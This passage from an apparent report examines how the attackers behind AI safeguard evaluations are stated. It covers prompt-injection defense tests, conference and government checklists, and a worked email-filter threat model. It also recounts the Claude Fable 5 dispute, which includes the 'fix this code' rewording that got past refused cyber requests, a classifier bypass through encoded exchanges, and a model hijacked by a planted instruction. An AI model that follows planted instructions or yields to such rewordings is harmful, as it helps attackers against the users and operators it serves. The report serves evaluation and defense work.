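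The proof also doesn't cover the text of the answer. To protect that text, the system has the model remove commands from untrusted material and then labels what is left. When Shkolnikov tested this on fresh material, the share of planted instructions that the system resisted rose from 27% to 94%. In one failure, the operator told the model to summarize the relationship between two characters, but the model followed an instruction planted in the user's channel and wrote a haiku. The haiku was harmless, but planted text could also make an answer misleading, and a reader might then take the action that the monitor would have refused.

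The system resisted adaptive attackers 87% of the time in a test of 30 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95%, so resistance may not have declined from 94% at all, or may have declined a lot. Shkolnikov gave his simulated outside attacker a judge to report which attempts had worked, and argues that a real outsider could do no better. That is a fair comparison of what the two attackers know, but a more skilled attacker, or one with hundreds of attempts instead of ten, might well do better. He concedes the general point, calling a defense that its own authors couldn't break "only a floor", and invites others to attack the system.

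A correct proof can also cover too little of what users want. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar. The action has to depend on text from a stranger, which these systems are built to prevent. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but that brings back a human decision for the attacker to target, and users who see many such requests may stop reading them.

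## Checklists, standards and a worked statement

Nobody has to fill in a standard form before publishing a defense. Researchers, conference organizers, government institutes and the European Union have each written down what they want to know about the attacker. Much of this is advice, and most of the binding rules concern other subjects.

### Lists that researchers offer as advice

The most detailed list is the checklist that Carlini and colleagues included in their guide in February 2019. Its first group of items covers flaws serious enough to invalidate a paper's whole claim. After a reminder not to follow the list mindlessly, the first substantive item is to state "a precise threat model", which they break down as follows:

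- The attacker knows how the defense works.
- The authors state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.
- If the authors justify the defense on security grounds, the attacker resembles a real one.
- The authors give a reason for any limit on how much the attacker may change an input.

Later items cover evidence that the attacks were strong enough to test the claim. Authors should plot attack success against the attacker's budget and check whether running an attack for twice as long makes it more successful. They should try any new attack on a defense that others have already broken, because an attack that fails there too is probably weak. If a defense rejects suspicious inputs, they should show how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on ordinary inputs.

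Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to release their code and trained models. They report that Athalye and colleagues, who studied defenses from ICLR 2018, spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them.

All of this is advice, and Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient", saying that some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy all of them. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have caught. Those evaluations mostly concerned image classifiers, so some items need adapting. For example, they want the plot of success against budget to continue until attacks always succeed. That is easy with images, because an attacker who can replace the whole image always succeeds, but an attacker limited to sending prompts may run out of money first.

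The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also advisory. It doesn't require authors to state a threat model, but those who do can use its terms to make their statements comparable.

A more recent list comes from *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of their actions. It classifies safety evidence by the stage of the decision process, what needs protecting, the level at which researchers measured the outcome, and how directly the evidence bears on the claim. In the survey's example, a robot loses track of an obstacle, predicts a clear path, chooses that path and cannot stop in time. Measuring the prediction error alone would not show whether the robot hits anything.

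Threat models for other AI systems should also state whether the outcome is measured for one component or for the whole system. In an email assistant, the share of planted instructions that a filter catches measures only the filter's performance. What matters to users is whether private mail leaves the mailbox, which depends on the whole assistant.

### Conference rules

USENIX runs one of the four leading computer security conferences. In its instructions for the 2027 conference, it says that all papers on the security of machine learning "should provide a threat model" that covers the attackers the authors have in mind, the parts of the system open to attack, generality, and the "practicality of the attack". This is the most direct request for a threat model in either conference's rules. But it suits attack papers better than defense papers, because USENIX doesn't ask what counts as success,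 what the attacker knows or how many attempts the attacker gets.

The request is also weaker than a strict requirement. The instructions for the 2026 conference contain the same sentence, but USENIX did not include the threat model in the separate list of rules that authors "MUST" follow to avoid rejection without review. Reviewers can still reject a paper because its threat model is poor or missing.

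USENIX's strict requirements concern ethics and research materials. In 2026, every submission needed an appendix on ethics and another on open science. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. The open-science appendix remains mandatory, and authors must describe the code, data and models needed to evaluate their main contributions or explain why they can't provide them. One accepted reason for withholding them is "adversarial risk", meaning that attackers might use them. Even then, USENIX wants authors to give reviewers confidential access if possible.

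By contrast, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reject any paper that lacks the conference's checklist but don't ask for a threat model in any of the 16 items in their guidelines. The first two items, on claims and limitations, come closest. Under these, authors should say how far they expect their results to generalize, point out "any strong assumptions" and discuss what happens when those assumptions fail. A careful author could describe the attacker there. Under the item on computing resources, authors should also report the processors, memory and time used in each experiment, which would show part of what an attack requires.

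The "Safeguards" item on the NeurIPS checklist concerns the release of models or data that others could misuse. Researchers could therefore answer all 16 questions truthfully without saying which attacker their defense is meant to stop. NeurIPS also tells authors that answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Both conferences also have rules for authors who find a weakness in someone else's system, including those who break a deployed defense. NeurIPS (2026) says they should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. In its 2026 ethics guidelines, which it still recommends to authors, USENIX expects them to tell the responsible party as soon as they discover the weakness, unless they have strong reasons for a different timetable. It warned that it might reject a paper if the authors had not done so before submitting and did not give a convincing reason for the delay.

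### Government guidance and the EU code

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, addresses companies instead of academic authors. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. List the safeguards and describe them.
3. Collect evidence that they work, some of it from outsiders.
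4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

In the first step, the institute suggests turning a rule from a company's usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards make such use impossible. It then says it is "valuable" to add the threat actors and any assumptions.

The sample requirement needs to name an attacker. Without one, it covers every user, however skilled or well funded, and one determined expert could show that the safeguards don't meet it. A company could instead promise to stop a specific group, such as users without security training who spend less than a week trying, and then test whether it had succeeded.

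The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a later example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument includes an estimate of how much effort attackers would need to evade the safeguards, so it takes the attackers' resources into account.

Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), AI providers are "required to specify the threat actors" their security measures address, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code calls this statement a security goal. The measures ASIS describes include keeping a register of every device that stores a model's parameters, preventing copies on unmanaged devices and restricting entry to data centers.

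These measures target people who want to steal the model, such as hackers or dishonest employees. A company can therefore describe thieves in detail under this goal without mentioning users who jailbreak the model or strangers who plant instructions in emails. Signing the code is also optional. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

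### A statement for an email filter

Together, these documents cover most of what a threat-model form for prompt-injection defenses would need, but none of them provides a complete one. The example below is for an email assistant that can search, read, draft and send email for its user. A filter checks each incoming message before the assistant sees it and withholds any that seem to contain planted instructions. The product and all the numbers are invented.

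| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Protected system | Filter version 2.3, which withholds messages that score above 0.8, in front of assistant version 14. English email only. Attachment reading is off. |
| Attacker's goal | To make the assistant send the user's private mail to an address the attacker controls. |
| Success condition | The outgoing mail log shows a message to that address containing a code word that testers hid in the mailbox. A program checks the log. |
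| Knowledge | The attacker knows the filter's design and training data and the assistant's standing instructions. They don't have the filter's parameters and can't see its scores. |
| Writable channels | The subject line and body of emails to the user, including text hidden from view. Nothing else. |
| Attempts | 2,000 practice emails to the attacker's own accounts, then five emails to each target. |
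| Cost | Up to $500 of computing, 40 hours of skilled work, and an open-weight model that no longer refuses requests. |
| Excluded attackers | Anyone with the filter's parameters, the user's password or access to the assistant's software. Users who jailbreak their own assistant. Senders who try to make the filter withhold honest mail. |
| Changes that void the result | A new assistant model or tool, a different threshold, another language, attachment reading, a leak of the filter's parameters, or more practice per account. |

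Readers need to know why the developers chose these limits. They set the figure of 2,000 practice emails because the service stops a trial account after 200 emails and they assume that an attacker will open ten accounts. The limit on trial accounts is therefore part of the defense, and the result no longer applies if the marketing department raises it. The UK institute's fourth step, regular reassessment, would also catch changes outside the company's control, such as a new kind of attack.

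The developers should disclose a weakness in the success condition. If the assistant paraphrases a private message and leaves out the code word, the program will miss the leak. The developers would have to read a sample of the outgoing mail to find out how often this happens.

The developers also have to match each claim to a test. For the main claim, they recruit four teams after version 2.3 is final. Two write attacks by hand, two use automated methods, and all four get the full budget. After practicing, each team sends five emails to each of 200 simulated users it hasn't attacked before. The developers report the most successful team's result, because a real attacker might be as good as that team. The teams also attack the assistant without the filter, using the same budget.

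| Claim | Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops people who copy old attacks | 1,000 published injections, one email each | 220 succeed | 4 succeed |
| Resists the attacker described above | Best of four teams, five emails to each user | 124 of 200 users lose mail | 18 of 200 users lose mail |
| Lets honest mail through | 10,000 ordinary emails | None withheld | 30 withheld |
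| Keeps the assistant useful | 500 ordinary tasks, no attack | 465 completed | 455 completed |
| Keeps it useful under attack | 500 tasks with a planted email in the mailbox | 410 completed | 440 completed |

The first row gives an attack success rate of 0.4%, and the second gives 9%. A company could truthfully advertise either figure, but only the second applies to the attacker in the statement. With 200 users, the 95% confidence interval for that second figure runs from about 6% to 14%.

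The result also depends on the budget. Suppose the best team would have reached 7 users if it had stopped practicing after 500 emails, 12 after 1,000 and 18 after 2,000. This fails Carlini and colleagues' check, since doubling the practice from 1,000 to 2,000 emails raised successes by half. The claim is true for the stated attacker, but the team was still improving when its budget ran out, so readers shouldn't assume that someone with 4,000 practice emails would also stop at 9%.

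### What one vague entry can do

Suppose the developers had described the writable channels only as "incoming email" and left out the attachment setting. A year later, a researcher hides instructions in PDF invoices and extracts the code word from 31 of 50 test mailboxes.

An office manager whose staff receive invoices all day concludes that the company's claim was false. Attachments arrive with incoming email, so the attacker was allowed to write in them, and 62% is far above 9%. An engineer at the company concludes that the claim still holds, because every email in the original test carried its instructions in the subject line or body, so the claim never covered attachments. The phrase "incoming email" fits both readings, so no further experiment can settle which is right.

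Under the full statement, the attack is outside the threat model and doesn't refute the claim. The 9% applies only with attachment reading off, and the researcher must have turned it on for the assistant to open the invoices. Anyone who uses attachments still needs to know about the attack. With the full statement, the manager would also have known before buying the filter that nobody had tested it for a job her staff do every day.

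The vague version makes the filter appeal to more customers and helps the developers defend themselves against blame after an attack.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of checklists argue that authors will fill in the required entries without thinking. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that following their own list blindly would probably be counterproductive.

There is little direct evidence on how well papers state their threat models. The review by Apruzzese and colleagues found that 27% of papers never mentioned cost, but it covered only one part of a threat model and stopped at 2021. More recently, mohannadcse, a reviewer for a leading security conference, wrote in *Reviewing at S&P 2026* that many papers treated the threat model "as a formality rather than a foundation". That is one person's impression of the papers they received, but it suggests that the problem is often a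 poor threat model, not a missing one.

Ethics sections are a better-documented comparison. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues searched papers from the four leading security conferences for ethics-related terms. In 2024, before any of the four required an ethics section in every paper, 22.3% of the papers contained such terms. USENIX introduced that requirement for 2025 and rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

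Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 researchers, half senior and half junior. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the ethics section. One senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. But more than half of the 20 said that writing the section helped them reflect on their work. One argument Hantke and colleagues report for making the section mandatory is that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who don't realize that ethics applies to them. Those authors would skip a voluntary section. The interviews show how a requirement can help or fail, but 20 people are too few to estimate how often either happens.

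Both arguments also apply to threat models. Some authors would copy the entries, while others would notice that they had never decided what their attacker knows. But unlike an ethics section, a threat model can be checked against the experiments in the same paper. If authors copy a sentence about an attacker who knows the defense and then test only old prompts, reviewers can see the mismatch. Entries that require a version number, a query budget or a success condition are also harder to fill with stock phrases than a heading such as "discuss your threat model".

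Checking for consistency can't reveal whether the attacker is worth stopping, so reviewers still have to judge that for themselves.

Reviewers' reactions also affect how honestly authors fill in the form. For the email filter, an honest author might write "not tested" beside attackers who have the filter's parameters. If reviewers punish that answer, the next author will have a reason to leave the entry vague. NeurIPS addresses this problem in its own checklist by accepting "no" with a proper justification and telling reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. A conference that made threat models mandatory would need the same rule.

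## How AI developers state the limits of deployed safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models, to the public on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for more than two weeks. The dispute was over whether the safeguards had failed, which depended on what Anthropic had promised they would stop. Anthropic published a detailed list of what they were meant to do only after the controls ended.

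### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend important software. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the user. Anthropic reported in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

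Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report released with the model, shows the capabilities that the classifiers have to block. In one test, models tried to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Without safeguards, the new model succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that an early version of the new model could attack small company networks with weak security once it had initial access to them.

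Anthropic described the attackers it expected in general terms. In cybersecurity, it expected people who could profit from attacks and would work hard to get past the safeguards. In biology, it worried about "well-resourced malicious actors". It also wanted to stop competitors in authoritarian countries from distilling the model. It didn't specify a budget for any of these attackers. It said it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) so slow and costly to find that Anthropic could detect it before anyone used it at scale. It added that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

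The evidence came from several tests, each with a different attacker:

| Test | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks | Makes no attempt to evade the safeguards | Safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average |
| Requests sent by an outside partner | Sends single requests, with or without one of 30 public jailbreaks | The model complied with none |
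| Automated red-teamer | Gets 400 turns and starts again when blocked | More resistance than earlier public Claude models |
| Bug bounty | Outside testers, over 1,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Government specialists with a brief testing period | Progress toward a universal jailbreak |

The first two rows provide little evidence about attackers who adapt. The automated red-teamer did adapt, but most of its tasks were simple. The bug bounty comes closest to testing the main claim, although 1,000 hours is hard to interpret without the number of testers and their skill, which Anthropic doesn't give in the launch post. Anthropic also doesn't state there how quickly it would detect a jailbreak in use. Readers need that figure because the stated aim depends on how fast Anthropic notices jailbreaks compared with how fast attackers find them. AISI's result is the least reassuring,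 and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it at launch.

### "Fix this code"

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who described the method in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. The model refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the patches, using several manual steps.

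A model has to find a flaw in code before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’*, published in Fortune, that an attacker could therefore use a request to fix code to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

The export controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government cited national security in its letter without giving specifics. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government didn't publish the order.

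Outsiders know the officials' reasoning mostly from press reports. Officials decided that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Amazon's chief executive had met White House officials shortly before the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak first, according to a Tom's Hardware story listed in *Fable 5 is back* by the blogger qiaeru (2026).

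Under the reported reasoning, any jailbreak counts as a failure. Anthropic had claimed much less for its safeguards. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that it had never promised to stop narrow bypasses, and that attackers gained nothing from this one. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals argued similarly in an open letter that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

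The comparison is good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but weaker evidence that the safeguards worked as intended, because Fable 5 had refused the same job when the researchers asked for it directly. Anthropic's account also became less flattering over time. On June 12 it described "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but flaws researchers had planted in new code were not previously known, and Anthropic didn't mention the exploit demonstration until June 30.

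Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the request was a bypass. She argued that defenders find, fix and test every day, and that removing that ability would make the model worse at defense. The security technologist Schneier (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

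A separate claim shows that whether a safeguard has failed can depend on how "jailbreak" is defined. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after launch and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that a true jailbreak would have to get past the classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. In ordinary usage, though, getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse is a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless.

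Jailbreak counts also depend on which harmful requests are counted. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic's partner had tried 30 public techniques and found none that worked. The two results may both be right, because the partner counted only harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. Hall's figures show a large improvement between models, but also that "no known jailbreak works" would have been false as a general claim.

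### Four categories and a safety margin

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. According to *Fable’s return and fallout*, it did so after Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique Amazon found. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do and don't aim to block, sorted into four categories:

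| Category | What the classifiers should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block all of it | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data |
| High-risk dual use | Block it until Anthropic can restrict access to known defenders | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find |
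| Benign use | Allow it; any block is probably an error | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, studying how malware works |

The list does not cover activities such as cheating in games, getting the model to reveal its standing instructions, or fraud that involves no hacking.

The list is far more testable than the launch post, and it would have given both sides a basis for their arguments in June. However, it describes activities and contains little about attackers. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. A classifier can't determine either, so the safeguard treats a hospital's security tester and a criminal alike. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases the decision on the content of the request, and argues that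 this would make refusals more consistent and let each organization adjust them to its own risks.

The boundary between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding is hard to test. A request is high-risk if only Fable 5 could find the flaw and low-risk if other models could find it too. A tester must run rival models on the same code to classify a result, and the boundary moves whenever a rival improves.

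The list doesn't completely settle the Amazon case. Fixing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that weaker models also find is low-risk. But the list classes exploit development as high-risk, and Anthropic says in the same post that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so it seems the classifiers should have stopped the single exploit demonstration. A defender would reply that testing a patch often requires code that triggers the flaw. Fable 5 produced one forbidden output if judged by the activity, but nothing of note if judged by what the attacker gained.

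Anthropic uses a "safety margin" for borderline cases like this. It sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Fable 5 has a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and Anthropic says that Amazon's technique only reached into the margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one technique whose details Anthropic already had, not rewordings of it. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities.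 The new classifier made Fable 5 more consistent, but it can't have hindered attackers much.

The classifier did hinder defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging but didn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that such coding and debugging was the daily work of defense and that most of the organizations affected would never qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic later moved toward her position. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, it said the new model would block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but would allow vulnerability discovery in source code. Claims about Fable's safeguards therefore need to specify a version and a date.

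### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The redeployment post also sorted jailbreaks by what they get the model to do. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous behavior. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific harmful behavior, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can't do much else with it. A universal jailbreak allows a wide range of harmful behavior. Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks reported so far as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

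A claim that no universal jailbreak exists is only as clear as the definition of the term, which changed during June. In a footnote to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". On June 12 it described a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and on June 30 one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors. A prompt that unlocked all exploit development but left the malware blocks in place would probably be universal under the last definition but not under the first. A developer that used the first definition could therefore keep claiming for longer that no universal jailbreak exists.

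A narrow jailbreak can also be serious if the attacker needs only one thing. Someone who wants to break into one kind of server doesn't need the same prompt to write ransomware. Breadth matters more for attacks with many steps, because an attacker with only one narrow jailbreak will probably be unable to complete them all.

AISI's record supports Anthropic's warning that universal jailbreaks will turn up. The institute had found a way to bypass every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Government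 testers had already defeated Anthropic's classifiers this way once, by disguising harmful exchanges in a code that its detection methods missed, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In response, the company did more than patch the individual exploit.

Hours of specialist work are a more useful measure than a statement that nobody has succeeded, because readers can compare them with the effort a particular attacker would make. But the specialists had advantages, because in 2025 Anthropic gave government testers non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Attackers without that help would probably need longer, unless somebody shared a finished technique with them. The same article reports that AISI didn't get Claude Mythos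 5.1 before its release, so it lost the chance to find weaknesses that Anthropic could fix before launch.

### How the severity scale works

Anthropic blamed the June dispute partly on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. The first two of the scale's four axes measure what the attacker gets, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

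| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many different tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
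| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but then helps an expert break into banks would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

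The grader works through the scale in four steps:

1. Score capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, stop and record the jailbreak as CJS-0, or "informational".
2. Score the other three axes.
3. Add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level: CJS-0, CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
4. Raise the level if the scores seem to understate the real risk. Never lower it.

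Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". This partly justifies adding the scores, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful to an attacker as another, and ten times as easy to obtain, would be a hundred times as serious.

Addition also lets a low score on one axis offset a high score on another. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might reveal a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, and the second might be a mild nuisance. This is why the total is only a floor. Anthropic lists three reasons for raising it:

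- A single output is dangerous enough to need a response, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix available soon, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others that remain open.

The floor stops a developer from arguing a high total down, for example by promising a quick fix, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing low scores initially. The capability gain score matters most here because a zero on it ends the process.

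If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain and is rated CJS-0. It would keep that rating even though anybody could type "fix this code" and Moussouris thought the behavior couldn't meaningfully be fixed. Her objection is close to one of the reasons for raising the level of other jailbreaks. But if an official scored the capability gain as 1, all the other axes would count, and discoverability would probably score high.

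There is room for that disagreement because Anthropic reported that other models could find the same flaws, but not how many attempts or how much expert help each needed. Those details matter because, according to IT Brief New Zealand's summary of the draft, a technique can count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack takes. The baseline also changes over time, so a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw would have scored high in 2021 but would score zero today.

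### Who does the grading

A developer has an interest in its own model scoring low. Anthropic doesn't say in the draft who assigns the scores, who decides whether to raise the level, or who settles a dispute. It has a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, but it reviews the reports itself.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft with three older systems for software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organization decide how to respond. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood in one number. That makes it easier to use in a phone call between a company and a government, but two jailbreaks at the same level may call for different responses. Scores for software flaws are also easier to dispute, because an outside expert can often get a copy of the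 program and rerun the attack. The developer of a hosted model can change the classifier the next day, and the outsider can then no longer reproduce the result.

Finding a referee whom everyone accepts would also be hard. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has helped negotiate international export controls. According to an unnamed source in an Axios report that Kahn cites, the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and her involvement may have inflamed the dispute. CAISI has the technical skill, and Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so a developer in a dispute with that department might not see it as neutral. Senator Mark Warner, who criticized the June decision, asked Congress for a legal framework for testing and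 approving advanced models.

The scale is still an early draft open to comment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped write it, but that doesn't commit them to publishing scores for their own models. Its most immediate use may be to make disagreements more specific. If two people give the same item a 0 and a 2 for capability gain, an experiment could help settle the dispute.

### What system cards tell readers about attackers

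Developers usually describe their safeguards in system cards like the one for Fable 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best results, because these depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers don't have. The researchers found similar practices at the other companies and rated Anthropic as more open about comparisons with competitors.

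Simula also objected to reassuring headlines. The card's summary says that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, while Simula reports that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Both may be true, because the card separately covers adaptive attackers against coding, computer-use and browsing tools, and a good result on one test is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who works through a different tool. Simula found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and called the pattern an industry-wide problem.

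Published results may describe a model with its safeguards on or off. For its December report on three OpenAI models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI turned off their cyber safeguards and warned that the results don't reflect public use. Anthropic also says which version it tested. It reported hacking results only for Mythos 5, reasoning that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because the classifiers consistently caught the test tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. This reasoning holds for people who don't try to get past the classifiers.

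Test results with the safeguards on and off cover only an attacker who hasn't tried to bypass them and one who has defeated them completely. Most real attackers are somewhere in between. To inform readers about those attackers, a developer also has to report how much time, skill and money it takes to defeat the safeguards completely.

The risk levels that developers use mostly describe the model rather than the attacker. Anthropic's lower tier for cyber risk covers a model that gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still depends on people, and the upper tier covers one that runs novel operations by itself. Neither tier specifies who gets the help. Changes in wording can also alter which attackers count. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats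 with its bioweapon filters off*. By August 2026 it applied to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help to relevant attackers but didn't meet the new threshold. The old wording covered attackers who already have some expertise and would only work faster with AI, but the new wording may not.

Anthropic used a clearer format in a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which summarizes the threat model before describing the safeguards so that readers can judge each measure against it. Readers can also compare the attackers a system card assumes with those in reports of real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological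 misuse, although the cases include only people whom Anthropic caught.

### What a developer may keep secret

Developers have good reasons to leave out some details. A complete threat model for a biological safeguard might explain which step in making a weapon is hardest and how a model could help with it. Publishing a classifier's exact threshold would help an attacker tune a prompt. But readers can't check a claim if the developer leaves out the details that define it.

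Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. In a February 2026 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It showed the removed text to an internal review team, promised to show it to some outside reviewers, and asked all of them whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to the brokerage Webull.

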